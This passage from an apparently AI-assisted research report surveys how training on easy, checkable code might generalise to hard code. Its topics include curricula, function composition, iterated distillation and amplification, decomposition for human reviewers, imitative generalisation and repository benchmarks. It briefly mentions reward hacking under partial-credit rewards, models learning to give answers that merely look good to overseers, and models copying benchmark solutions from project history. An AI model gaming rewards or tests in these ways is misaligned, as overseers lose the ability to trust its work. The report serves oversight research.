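Before training, the model rarely solved problems beyond the basic level. Its improvement after training shows easy-to-hard generalisation in code, but the improvement shrinks quickly as problems get further from the basic level, much as it did in the fine-tuning experiments on mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers did not train a model on the hard simulations for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap training on the basic problems closed. Even GPT-5 had a pass rate near zero on many of the hardest versions, so training on hard problems might not have helped much either.

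### When every attempt fails

DELTA also contains problems that a model never solves by chance. They use a small language that the researchers devised for a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In one family, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each, and it learned nothing from ordinary GRPO, as expected from the arithmetic.

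To get training started, the researchers rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This soon stopped helping on its own, and almost no program passed every test. After about 100 updates, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The pass rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, including on problems the model had not trained on. A developer watching only the pass rate would probably have stopped the run too early. The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

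Partial credit still depends on tests for the hard problems, and it gives a generator more opportunities for reward hacking. Practising on easier families of problems is another way to get started, but the choice of family matters. Sun, Cao and colleagues first trained a model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The model almost completely mastered the target family after practising on puzzles about matching patterns of colours, but its pass rate stayed low after puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers. In both cases, the final stage used tests from the target family, so even the successful curriculum depended on tests for hard problems.

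### Whether known functions combine

A developer might hope to train a generator on each function that a large program needs and have it work out how to combine them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 functions that transform text, for example by removing repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16". A Llama model first learned what each one does. The researchers then hid the definitions and used GRPO to train the model to predict the output of one function, or of several applied in turn. They tested it on functions it had not seen combined.

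Training on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although training had included neither. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, which trains the model to imitate its own correct attempts, produced almost no such gain. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already knew the game's basic operations.

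Later work confirms that learning individual skills is seldom enough for a model to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations helped slightly when the test repeated one operation many times, but little or not at all when insertions and deletions alternated. When a task split into branches whose results had to be merged, accuracy fell quickly to almost zero, even though the model performed the single operations nearly perfectly. Training on short sequences improved accuracy on all three kinds of task, but accuracy on the branching tasks still dropped sharply as they grew. *OMEGA* (2025) had found the same weakness in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each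 of two skills but failed problems that needed both.

He and colleagues give two reasons. One is that errors accumulate, as they do when short solutions are joined into long ones. The other is that the model reaches intermediate states that its training on single operations never included.

Combinations may have worked much better in the bouncing-ball problems because the model didn't have to execute the program itself. It only had to put the code for gravity and the code for a moving container in the same program, and the computer then ran thousands of steps without error. In the text and data-structure experiments, the model had to carry out every operation and remember the result. Sun, Cao and colleagues also suggest that combining code mostly means merging modules, while a mathematical problem may require a new idea. Their result is better evidence about writing software than the text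 and data-structure experiments are, though it covers only one family of small simulations.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on algebra problems that chained together three to five parts, each of which the model could already do separately. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, and not at all if it had included none. The results of Yuan and colleagues seem to contradict this, perhaps because their training began with pairs, which the model could probably solve often enough to produce groups of attempts with both successes and failures. Chains of three to five parts may have produced only failures. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, direct reinforcement learning on chains of four text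 functions stayed below 3% accuracy. When the model first imitated solutions joined together from shorter ones, it reached about 40%. Reinforcement learning, the only one of these two steps that used the answers to the long chains, then raised accuracy to 50%.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does more than help a model choose better among things it could already do. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, controlled everything that a small model saw in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. But the skill can be uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that the models could handle more numbers than in training and new arrangements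 of the calculation. The models learned calculations that divide into equal halves earlier than long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided arrangements remained unreliable throughout, a weakness that an average pass rate would not show.

The practical lesson for a developer who has reliable tests only for short functions is to include small combinations of those functions in the training. These combinations can be easy to make. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

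Functions are just as easy to join, and running the combined program gives an expected output without further work from reviewers. But if the functions are incompatible, like the American date function and the late-fee code, the expected output is wrong and training rewards the model for reproducing the error.

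## Reducing a hard program to judgements people can make

Training on small combinations of functions may help a generator write longer programs, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether those programs are right. Like most of the methods so far, it also relies on the model to extend what it learned from easy code to hard code. Two proposals are meant to avoid this reliance. One splits a hard task into pieces that people can judge and trains the model on the reassembled answers. The other searches for written guidance that helps people judge easy code, then has people apply the same guidance to hard code.

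### Learning one level at a time

Iterated distillation and amplification is a training method for tasks that people can't do or judge as a whole but know how to break up. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, sort tasks into levels of increasing difficulty and train one model as follows:

1. The model learns to reproduce correct answers to the easiest tasks, at level 0.
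2. It learns to imitate people who split a task into tasks one level down and combine the answers.
3. It solves level-1 tasks by splitting them, answering the pieces and combining the results. This step is amplification.
4. It trains on those results until it can solve level-1 tasks in a single attempt. This step is distillation.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for level 2, then level 3, and so on.

In the billing system, level 0 might consist of functions that a reviewer can check in a few minutes, such as reading a date in the customer's format, looking up a customer's payment terms or adding thirty days to a date. Working out when an invoice becomes overdue uses all three, so it is a level-1 task. Charging a late fee is a level-2 task because it requires the overdue date, the size of the fee, a new line on the invoice and a message to the customer. Reviewers supply correct level-0 functions,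 and programmers show how they would split the larger tasks and join the pieces.

The generator can then write the overdue-date code by splitting the task, writing three functions and joining them. After doing this for many level-1 tasks, it trains on the results until it can write such code in one attempt. It can then build the late-fee code from four level-1 attempts and train on that too. People supervise the short functions and the splits, and nobody has to judge the late-fee code as a whole.

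Distillation reduces the number of attempts a task needs. If every task splits into four, a level-5 task contains 4⁵ = 1,024 level-0 pieces, but a generator that has mastered level 4 needs only four attempts. The Bash experiment by Shin and colleagues was a small version of this loop, since the generator trained on pipelines assembled from its own single commands.

Either half of the loop can fail. A network may be unable to do in one attempt what took a thousand smaller steps. Evans and colleagues use multiplication as an example. A model can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and continue down to single digits, but a small network can't learn to give the product of large numbers in one attempt, even when trained on correct answers. They suggest that a model could use its quick answer when it is confident and split the problem when it isn't.

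The other half requires that people can split every task into slightly easier ones, which Evans and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the programmers write a subtask as "read the invoice date" and leave out "in the customer's format", the generator may write a function that reads American dates, and distillation will then train it to repeat the mistake.

### Experiments where every split is exact

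In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In the one closest to programming, the model received 64 assignments, such as "x := f(y, z)", and had to find the value of one variable. To split this question, the expert looks up how x is defined, asks the model for the values of y and z, and then looks up the result of f for those values. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and applying a rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times.

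The model never saw a correct answer to a whole puzzle. At first it answered at random, so the expert could answer only questions that needed no help from it. The model learned to copy those answers, which let the expert use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeated. A second model learned to imitate how the expert split questions, so the team had to consult the expert only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training but used about twice the computation per question.

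The expert also saw only the facts it looked up, never the whole puzzle. Similarly, a programmer could split a change to the billing system into questions without reading all the system's files, as long as each question leads to a smaller part of the system.

However, the expert was a short program that always split the puzzles correctly. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks or whether a model could learn messy splits. The finished model also answers in one attempt and needn't follow the steps that produced its training data, so a reviewer can't check its answer by checking those steps.

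Another line of research trains networks on the steps of an algorithm. A neural program interpreter is a network that carries out an algorithm by calling named subprograms, as an ordinary program does. Reed and de Freitas introduced the design and trained it on traces, which are complete records of the calls an algorithm makes. The network learned to sort short lists but failed on longer ones. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, rewrote the traces so that the subprograms called themselves. For example, the new program for adding two long numbers adds one column and then calls itself on the remaining columns.

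| Task | Training traces | Test problems | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 100, with at most 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 6.7% | 100% |
| | | 90 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 numbers | 20 numbers | 30% | 100% |
| | | 70 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Ordering linked items | 1, with 5 items | 5 items | 6.7% | 100% |
| | | 70 items | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 30 random problems. Recursion works because the network's memory resets at every call, and each call takes a small, fixed number of steps and looks the same however long the list is. Without recursion, the network carries its memory through the whole list and can learn patterns that depend on the length of the training lists. When the bubble-sort program called itself in only one of the three necessary places, it sorted only 23% of three-number lists and no eight-number lists.

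Cai and colleagues proved that their trained networks would never fail. They listed every situation that could arise in a single call, including the cases where the program stops and the rules that reduce a problem to a smaller one, and checked the network on all of them. This is the strongest easy-to-hard result in this report, but it required traces that spelled out every step of a known algorithm, and the network carried out programs rather than writing them. The researchers note that the check becomes impractical when too many situations can arise in a call, as would happen with images or speech. The billing system has the same problem because its customer records can differ in countless ways.

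### Two hundred nearly perfect parts

The proof covers the whole algorithm because every part is certain to be right. When each part is only very likely to be right, errors accumulate:

chance that the whole is right = (chance that each part is right)^(number of parts)

If a change to the billing system has 200 parts and each is right with probability 0.99, the whole is right with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Reviewers who catch and fix 90% of the errors raise the probability to 0.999 for each part and to about 82% for the whole. For a 95% chance that the whole is right, the error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 3,900 parts.

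The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the whole program wrong. In practice, one misunderstanding may cause errors in many parts at once. If the errors all fell in the same 1% of programs, 99% of programs would be right even though each part was wrong 1% of the time. But shared errors are harder to catch if a model reviews its own code.

In iterated distillation and amplification, mistakes at one level become training data for the next. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, with accuracy slightly lower on questions that needed more rounds of splitting. If someone checks the assembled answers at each level, the error rate changes roughly as follows, as long as it stays small:

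next level's error rate ≈ parts per task × share of errors missed × this level's error rate

If each task has four parts and checks miss 10% of errors, each level has 0.4 times the error rate of the level below, so 1% falls to 0.4% and then 0.16%. With 20 parts per task, the error rate doubles at each level. A developer should therefore split a task into a few parts at a time, with a check after each split, rather than into 200 parts at once. But the checks have to be able to catch different errors. A mistake that survives the first review is likely to be subtle, and the second reviewer may miss it for the same reason. The formula also leaves out errors that first appear when someone joins correct parts.

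### Properties that no part has alone

Some important properties of a program belong only to the whole. A function that takes ten milliseconds to look up a customer is fast enough by itself, but a nightly job that calls it a million times will run for almost three hours. Either a function that returns invoices by number or the web page that calls it can check who is asking, but if each programmer assumed that the other's code did the check, anyone can read anyone's invoices. Shared state, meaning data that several parts can change, causes similar trouble. The code for a refund and the code for a late fee may each update a customer's balance correctly, but one of the updates can be lost if they run at the same time.

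One reply is to ask about the property directly and split that question into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. The person comparing them asks separately about cost, usefulness and possible risks, then splits each question further. For the billing system, someone could ask which functions change a customer's balance, and then whether any two of them can run at once. This could find the lost update, but it takes many more questions. Two hundred parts make 19,900 pairs, so a tool would have to rule out most of them before people looked at the rest.

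Christiano and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't need efficient splits. If ten copies of a model working together do only slightly better than one, their joint answer is still a useful training target. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have the conflicting interests that hamper human teams. This is a good reply to the complaint that splitting wastes effort, but it doesn't help when every copy overlooks a property of the program. The model learns from the joint answer, so if no copy considered permissions, distillation won't teach the model to check them.

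Programmers can also design the parts so that fewer such properties arise. Evans and colleagues expect the method to suit pure functional programming better than the usual style. A pure function's result depends only on its inputs, and it changes no data outside itself, so two pure functions can't overwrite each other's data. A billing system has to update balances, but its designers can confine the updates to a few places and review those carefully.

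These replies work better for some properties than for others. A developer can measure speed by running the assembled program and can reduce shared state through design. Security is harder, because an attacker looks for the combination of parts that nobody thought to ask about.

### Splitting programs in practice

*Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that writes contest programs in pieces. A language model plans a solution and turns the plan into short descriptions of functions, some of which call others. A code model then writes several versions of each function, and the system searches for a combination that passes the tests. With five functions and 16 versions of each, the versions can be combined into 16⁵, or about a million, programs, but writing the functions takes only about as much computation as writing 16 complete programs.

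The system solved 25.5% of the competition problems in APPS, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result. Planning alone doesn't explain the gain, because the code model solved only 6% of a sample of 100 problems when it wrote whole programs from the same plans. But the search relies on tests for the hard problem, so it helps a developer find a correct program only when checking is already easy.

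On HumanEval, which has simpler problems, the system wrote its own tests and solved 85% with a single final answer, up from an earlier record of 67%. Most of that gain probably came from the tests, because GPT-4 reached 81% when it used the same tests to choose among 32 whole programs. Current models solve such problems without help, so the study is more useful for showing where splitting helps and where it fails. In a sample of the problems the system solved, those that GPT-4 couldn't solve alone needed 4.2 functions on average, compared with 2.8 for the others.

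One of the two problems that GPT-4 solved only without the system shows the difficulty with shared state. The task was to convert a number to binary. The plans often had one function change a whole number that belonged to another, which Python doesn't allow. Each description made sense separately, but no set of functions could satisfy all of them. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that writing good splits is the main bottleneck. When one of them wrote the splits by hand, the system solved five of ten hard problems in six hours, compared with two when GPT-3 wrote them.

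*ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) splits programs by their intermediate results. Suppose a program must turn the list [5, 3, −4] into [9, 16, 25]. One model predicts what the list should be after the next step, here [25, 9, 16]. A second model writes a line of code to produce that list by squaring each number. The computer runs the line, and the models continue from the actual result until they reach the target.

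The team trained small models from scratch and tested them on programs that were longer than those in training or combined familiar operations in new ways. The stepwise method solved more of these problems than a model that wrote the whole program at once, by 44 percentage points for programs that edited text and 18 points for programs that processed lists of numbers. Most of the benefit came from working in steps and seeing the result of each one. A version that skipped the prediction did only 7 points worse on text programs and 5 points worse on list programs, and it was slightly better at writing longer list programs.

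A large language model, Google's PaLM 2, also improved when it worked this way, but it still solved few of the problems that required new combinations. Its average rose from 6 to 16 problems out of 200 on the version written in ordinary Python, with five attempts. The small models also had to be trained on programs already divided into steps, which Shi and colleagues could supply easily because they generated the programs automatically.

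Even so, intermediate results could help human reviewers. Someone who can't follow the late-fee code can still see that the first step should convert the date "03/04/2026" on a British customer's invoice to 3 April.

### Whether splitting helps people judge code

The experiments described so far replaced the human overseer with an algorithm or a set of tests. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 11 experts and 19 less experienced programmers to repair faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written to 30 contest problems. Some received the original program, and others a version that a language model had split into functions with descriptions, without changing its behaviour on the tests.

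| Programmers | Repaired, original program | Repaired, divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Expert | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With the divided programs, the less experienced group did about as well as experts who worked without them. The group also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of test cases passed. Nearly all the benefit came on problems that had taken the less experienced group more than 40 minutes. This result is among the most encouraging for developers who want better supervision of hard code, because reviewers who can repair a program can also supply a correct solution for training.

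To produce the splits, the team measured how helpful a split was by how quickly people's repairs raised the share of tests passed, then showed a language model five pairs of more and less helpful splits. From these, the model learned to criticise, revise and rank new ones. GPT-4 correctly predicted which of two splits would help people more 78% of the time. People who compared the splits without doing the repairs were right 49.5% of the time.

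This is a problem for iterated distillation and amplification, in which people demonstrate the splits. Even competent programmers may not know which splits make errors easy to find, so a developer should measure how well reviewers find errors with each kind of split before training a model to imitate it.

Wen and colleagues did not test programs with the subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and those errors are the main concern in oversight. The participants also knew that every program was faulty, and they could run some of the tests. A reviewer of the late-fee change, by contrast, has to decide whether anything is wrong, and clearly named functions could make a faulty program look more trustworthy. Dividing the programs also helped models judge them, but not enough to make them reliable. On the APPS problems, GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether its own programs were correct rose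 from 10% to 43%.

### Splitting the request instead of the code

A reviewer can't judge the billing system against requirements that nobody has written down. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies decomposition to writing those requirements. Its system turns a vague request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system revises the rest of the tree after each answer and finally writes a full requirements document.

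The team tested this on 37 websites. For each, they prepared a detailed list of the user's requirements. One language model played the user, and another counted how many of the requirements appeared in the finished document.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
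| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is Gemini's relative gain over free conversation. Compared with asking no questions, Gemini's gain was 19% and Claude's was under 4%. The benefit was larger in finished websites. When a coding agent built sites from the documents, the share of requirements that a model judged to be met rose from 34% without questions to 66% with the tree.

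Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the system that asks the questions. Penalizing each "don't care" answer requires no expert, but it raised the score only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards from a judge that knew the hidden requirements raised it to 55.9%.

In the billing system, such a tree could ask when a customer who joins on 31 January should next pay, and offer the end of February and 3 March as options. Most users could answer that without reading any code, but the system has to generate the question first. The simulated users had a complete list of what they wanted, which real customers rarely have, and the only real user in the study worked through ten cases. The method supervises the requirements, but someone else has to check whether the code meets them. The team also warns that the system could build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong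 goal.

### Imitative generalisation

Decomposition works best when each piece contains what a person needs to judge it. But some knowledge, such as the unwritten conventions a new programmer picks up over months on a project, comes only from seeing many examples. Imitative generalisation is a proposal for getting that knowledge into a form people can examine and use. Paul Christiano proposed it as "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes explained a simplified version under the newer name.

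The method searches for guidance, written z, such as a page of notes about the project. Good guidance has to seem plausible to people before they look at the examples, and it has to help them give the right answers on easy cases. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out, the search looks for the z that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(right answer | easy case, z)

The prior is the probability that people assign to the guidance before seeing the examples. P is the probability that a person would assign to the right answer if they took the guidance as true. Asking people about every candidate guidance would take too long, so models learn to predict both judgements. Once the search has found the best guidance, people use it to judge a random sample of hard cases, and a final model learns to imitate their judgements and judges the rest.

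Suppose the easy cases are five short billing functions that reviewers have already marked as right or wrong for the project, and the search has produced two notes:

| Note | Prior | Probability given to each right answer | Prior × probability of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every date has the month first." | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.019 |
| "Dates follow the customer's country." | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.236 |

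The second note is favored by about 12.6 to 1, even though people initially find the first more plausible because the company is American. This is because the first note does no better than guessing on the five functions. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking as multiplying them. A reviewer who uses the second note when reviewing the late-fee change knows to check how the code reads British dates.

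The prior matters most when two notes fit the easy cases equally well. A third note might read "Functions with 'uk' in their names put the day first". If the five functions happen to fit this rule, the note also gives each right answer a probability of 0.9. A network trained directly on the functions could learn either rule, and the naming rule would fail on late-fee code that serves customers in every country. People would probably find it odd that a function's name would decide how customers write dates. If they gave the naming note a prior of 0.01, the note about customers' countries would be 40 times as probable.

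The final model still generalises, but only from a random sample of hard cases to other hard cases of the same kind. People generalise from easy code to hard code, using guidance they can inspect. This should reduce the risk that the model learns to give whatever answer looks best to its overseers, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats as a main reason for the proposal. People may still misapply the guidance to a change across forty files.

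### Guidance that nobody can read

A page of notes can't hold everything a strong model learns from millions of programs. If developers want the final model to perform as well as one trained directly, the guidance may have to be so long that a person could consult only small parts of it, perhaps by asking another model to find and summarise the relevant passages. That model would need supervision too, so the proposal may depend on decomposition after all.

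Christiano has since moved away from the idea of summarising a huge text. He now expects the guidance will have to reflect the structure of the trained network. Geoffrey Irving, who has also worked on the proposal, thinks the guidance may well be the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People would then need tools to understand what a network has learned before they could use the guidance or judge whether it was plausible.

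The prior is even harder to estimate. To judge one function, a reviewer may need only the note about dates, but scoring the guidance means considering all of it together. A thousand notes could each look reasonable while two contradict each other or several together imply something absurd. A person who sees a few notes at a time can't reliably detect this. People can also misjudge plausibility. In the example, if they had thought the first note more than about 19 times as likely as the second, five functions would not have been enough to change the result.

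Researchers don't seem to have tested the whole procedure on code. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Barnes said in an interview that no version looked workable yet, although she thought the direction was right. The closest evidence is the linter experiment by Naik and colleagues. Written rules seemed to produce the transfer to harder practices in that experiment, but people supplied the rules and the model applied them.

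A developer could feasibly run a modest test on a project whose maintainers know its conventions but haven't written them down. A model would propose notes based on a hundred approved functions. Reviewers from outside the project would rate the notes for plausibility and use them to predict which other short functions the maintainers had accepted. They would then use the best notes to judge larger changes that the maintainers had audited thoroughly. If they judged those changes more accurately than both reviewers without notes and a model trained directly on the same hundred functions, the guidance would have carried over. Because the test would use guidance short enough to read, it would not solve the problems of size and the prior.

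## From single functions to whole repositories

Most of the experiments so far used programs of a few dozen lines or fewer. Benchmarks made from real codebases come closest to measuring how a model trained on date functions would handle the late-fee change. Several recent studies have trained models on short or narrow tasks and tested them on these benchmarks.

### How a benchmark scores a change to a repository

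SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern. Its tasks come from issues, which are reports of faults or missing features, in 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the change that a programmer made to resolve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and it produces a patch, or set of edits. A computer then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

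- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

The patch counts as a success only if every test passes. For the late-fee change, the fail-to-pass tests might check the fee on a British invoice, and the pass-to-pass tests might check that refunds and renewals still work. A benchmark of single functions has no pass-to-pass tests because there is no other code to break.

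The patches are surprisingly short. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, give the average as 33 lines of code for SWE-bench, compared with 7 for HumanEval. Much of the added difficulty must therefore lie in work other than writing code. An agent, meaning a model that works over many turns with tools such as a command line and a file editor, typically goes through five stages, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, list as follows:

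1. It explores the repository to find the relevant code.
2. It writes a short script that reproduces the fault.
3. It edits the code, often in several files.
4. It runs the script again to see whether the fault has gone.
5. It tries unusual inputs.

A model that writes a single function does only the third of these. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the actions of successful agents on three kinds of repository work and found that exploration made up the largest share. The repositories in one of their training sets averaged 2,925 functions, so finding the right function is a substantial task in itself.

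### Benchmarks that wear out

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which most of the studies below use. It stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a working patch that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description. About 82 problems were flawed, or one in six of the full set, so the highest score a model could fairly earn would be around 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions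 from training.

These flaws matter less for comparing two small models that score 20% and 35%, because the audit covered only problems that a much stronger model had trouble with. But a model may have seen some of the solutions in pretraining.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Some of its tasks would take a professional days, and many patches span several files. The best model solved 23.3% at launch. Eight months later, according to OpenAI, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. One review marked 27.4% of the public tasks as flawed and another marked 34.1%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In one task, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two. The analytics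 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solution from the project's recorded history.

Other successors require more work per task. *SWE-EVO* (2025) gives the agent a project's release notes and requires it to make all the changes between versions. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents upgrade a software package through a series of releases, building on their own earlier changes. Nine combinations of frontier models and tools resolved 44.8% on average. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, and each attempt uses 27.2 million tokens on average. Frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

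Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) comes closest to the late-fee change. It uses private codebases licensed from companies, and its tasks include billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. The best agent, using Anthropic's Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. There are only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily change that figure, but it is far below the scores on public repositories.

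Like contest problems, all these benchmarks depend on automatic tests, and they can't tell whether a maintainer would accept a patch that passes.

### Training on parts of the job

The most direct study of transfer to repositories is the one by Xie and colleagues. They trained agents on four tasks, none of which asks the agent to resolve an issue:

- Function localisation gives a short description, and the agent must find the function it describes and add a comment there.
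- Issue localisation gives a real issue, and the agent must find the code responsible and leave a comment with a plan for the fix.
- Dependency search names a function, and the agent must find and mark everything that this function calls.
- Function generation removes the body of a function, and the agent must write it again.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024, on recordings of successful attempts at these tasks by stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares the result for the 32-billion-parameter model with the results of training on three collections of recordings in which agents resolved issues: SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. The test-writing and library-building columns show success on two other kinds of repository work.

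| Training data | Recordings | Resolving issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym's four tasks | 4,470 | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Training on the narrow tasks raised the number of resolved issues in SWE-bench Verified from 35 to 162 out of 500. This gain is 187% of the gain from training on SWE-Gym, 93% of that from R2E-Gym and 77% of that from SWE-smith. SWE-smith is the fairest comparison because its training set is closest in size, though different models may have produced the recordings. That 77% is high for a transfer experiment, and on the other two kinds of work the narrow tasks did better than any of the three collections.

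A smaller comparison used training sets of nearly equal size. The 7-billion-parameter model resolved 1.8% of issues before training and 10.6% after training on SWE-Gym's 491 recordings. It resolved 12.8% after training on 500 recordings of function localisation instead, and 7.8% after training on 500 of function generation. Learning to find code helped more than learning to write it, which fits the large share of time that agents spend exploring.

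The narrow tasks were not easy, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at only 70% of a sample of function localisation tasks and 50% of function generation tasks. Like the date function, though, they are easy to grade, because a program can check whether the comment is in the right place. The training data also included some supervision on hard tasks. The team kept an issue-localisation recording only if the comment was in a file that the real fix had changed, and the recordings contain a strong model's plans for resolving real issues. Function localisation used no issues, so its result is less affected by this supervision. But the student still copied a model that was already good at repository work, and may have picked up habits that no reviewer of short functions could have taught it.

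### What failed to transfer

Xie and colleagues also trained agents on the kind of task that most of the earlier experiments used. They took contest problems from LiveCodeBench and put each one in a nearly empty repository, so that the agent used the same tools as on SWE-bench. This training did not transfer effectively, and it did worse than training agents to write documentation for functions in real repositories, a task that requires hardly any programming.

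This is probably the study's most important negative result for someone hoping to supervise a model only on date functions. A fifteen-line function in its own file gives a model no practice in exploring a repository, but the same function inside a real repository does, and a reviewer can check it just as easily. The test covered only 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems, and a stronger starting model might already be able to explore a repository, in which case contest problems could help more.

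Details of the recordings also mattered more than one would expect. When the team changed function localisation so that the agent stated its answer in a message instead of editing a file, performance on SWE-bench fell sharply. Recordings from OpenAI's o3-mini made the student worse, because that model often put its reasoning and its actions in separate turns, and the student learned to reason without acting. Joining the turns fixed this without changing the content. A failed transfer may therefore be due more to the format of the training data than to the difficulty of the tasks.

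Variety also helped. Students trained on 500 recordings did better when each recording came from a different repository than when all 500 came from seven. Training on the repositories used in the test gave no advantage, so the students seem to have learned general habits rather than facts about particular projects.

### From a fixed workflow to a free agent

Yang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained Kimi-Dev, a model with 72 billion parameters, to find files, write fixes and write tests within a fixed workflow. In such a workflow, a program decides the order of the steps, and the model only has to do one short task at a time, such as finding the faulty file or rewriting it. Each task has a checkable answer. They then asked whether those skills would carry over when the model had to run the whole process itself.

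After fine-tuning on SWE-smith's 5,016 recordings of agents at work, Kimi-Dev resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt as an agent free to choose its own steps. It needed only about 100 recordings to match what the original pretrained model achieved after fine-tuning on all 5,016.

The team also evaluated each agent's first complete fix before any testing. Across three runs, these untested fixes were right in 605 cases for Kimi-Dev and 484 for the original model. Further testing and revision added 113 successes for Kimi-Dev and 94 for the original. Most of Kimi-Dev's advantage was already there in the first fix, and writing that fix is the skill the workflow had trained most directly.

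This is good evidence that skills learned one step at a time carry over to an agent that chooses its own steps. It is weaker support for easy-to-hard generalisation, because Kimi-Dev's training included many hard tasks. The model was trained on about 150 billion tokens of data, mostly issues and changes from GitHub, and its reinforcement learning rewarded fixes that passed the tests for real issues. Much of the benefit seems to come from the 150 billion tokens, since a version trained only on them caught up with the later versions once it was given 200 agent recordings.

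### From short tasks to long ones

Other studies vary the number of steps but keep the kind of work the same. None uses repository-level tasks, but they are relevant to what happens when an agent needs a hundred turns to make a change instead of ten.

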